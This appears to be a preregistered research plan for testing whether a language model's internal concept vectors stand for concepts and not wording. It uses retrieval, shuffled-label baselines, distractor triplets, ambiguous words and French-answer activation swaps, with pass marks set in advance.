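The plan uses 20 pairs of similar concepts, such as MOON and SUN, and five ambiguous words with two meanings each, for a total of 50 concepts. Each concept has six descriptions that share no important words, one for each template, and all six templates end in the same token. The researcher replaces any of the 300 prompts that the model completes incorrectly. The researcher uses five of the pairs only to choose the layer and strength of the swaps, and takes the results from the other 40 concepts.

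1. **Retrieval.** Set aside one template at a time, make the vectors from the other five, and find the nearest of the 50 vectors for each remaining prompt. Subtract each template's mean first.
2. **Baselines.** Repeat the analysis 1,000 times with shuffled labels, and once with the average starting vectors of the descriptions.
3. **Triplets.** For each of the 30 concepts in the other 15 pairs, change a word or two in one description so that it fits the partner concept. Compare the original with this distractor and with another description of the same concept, all in the same template.
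4. **Ambiguous words.** For each prompt, check whether the vector for the right meaning is closer than the vector for the other one.
5. **Swaps.** Turn each of the 30 concepts into its partner in two prompts that call for a French answer. A swap succeeds if the partner's French name becomes more likely than both the original French name and the partner's English name. As controls, add random directions and differences between unrelated concepts, all of the same length.

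The researcher sets the pass marks before looking at any results. The pass marks below are judgement calls, but they are far above chance.

| Test | Trials | Expected by chance | Counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 240 | about 5 right | fewer than 192 right, or a lead of less than 24 over the starting vectors |
| Shuffled labels | 1,000 repeats | – | more than 10 repeats reach the real score |
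| Triplets | 30 | 10 right | fewer than 24 right |
| Ambiguous words | 60 | 30 right | fewer than 48 right |
| Swaps | 60 | the rate of the controls | fewer than 30 successes, or less than three times the better control |

If the starting vectors alone get more than 216 right, a lead of 24 is impossible, and the descriptions need rewriting before the test can be informative. Otherwise, failure on the retrieval or shuffled-label test means that the prompts don't produce a stable vector for each concept. If the vectors pass the retrieval test but fail on the triplets, they mostly reflect wording, even if steering succeeds. Failure only on the ambiguous words suggests that the vectors stand for words rather than concepts.

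If only the swaps fail, the vectors identify the concepts, but there is no evidence that the model uses them in this form. The wrong answers are also worth recording because an English name and an unchanged French name indicate different problems.
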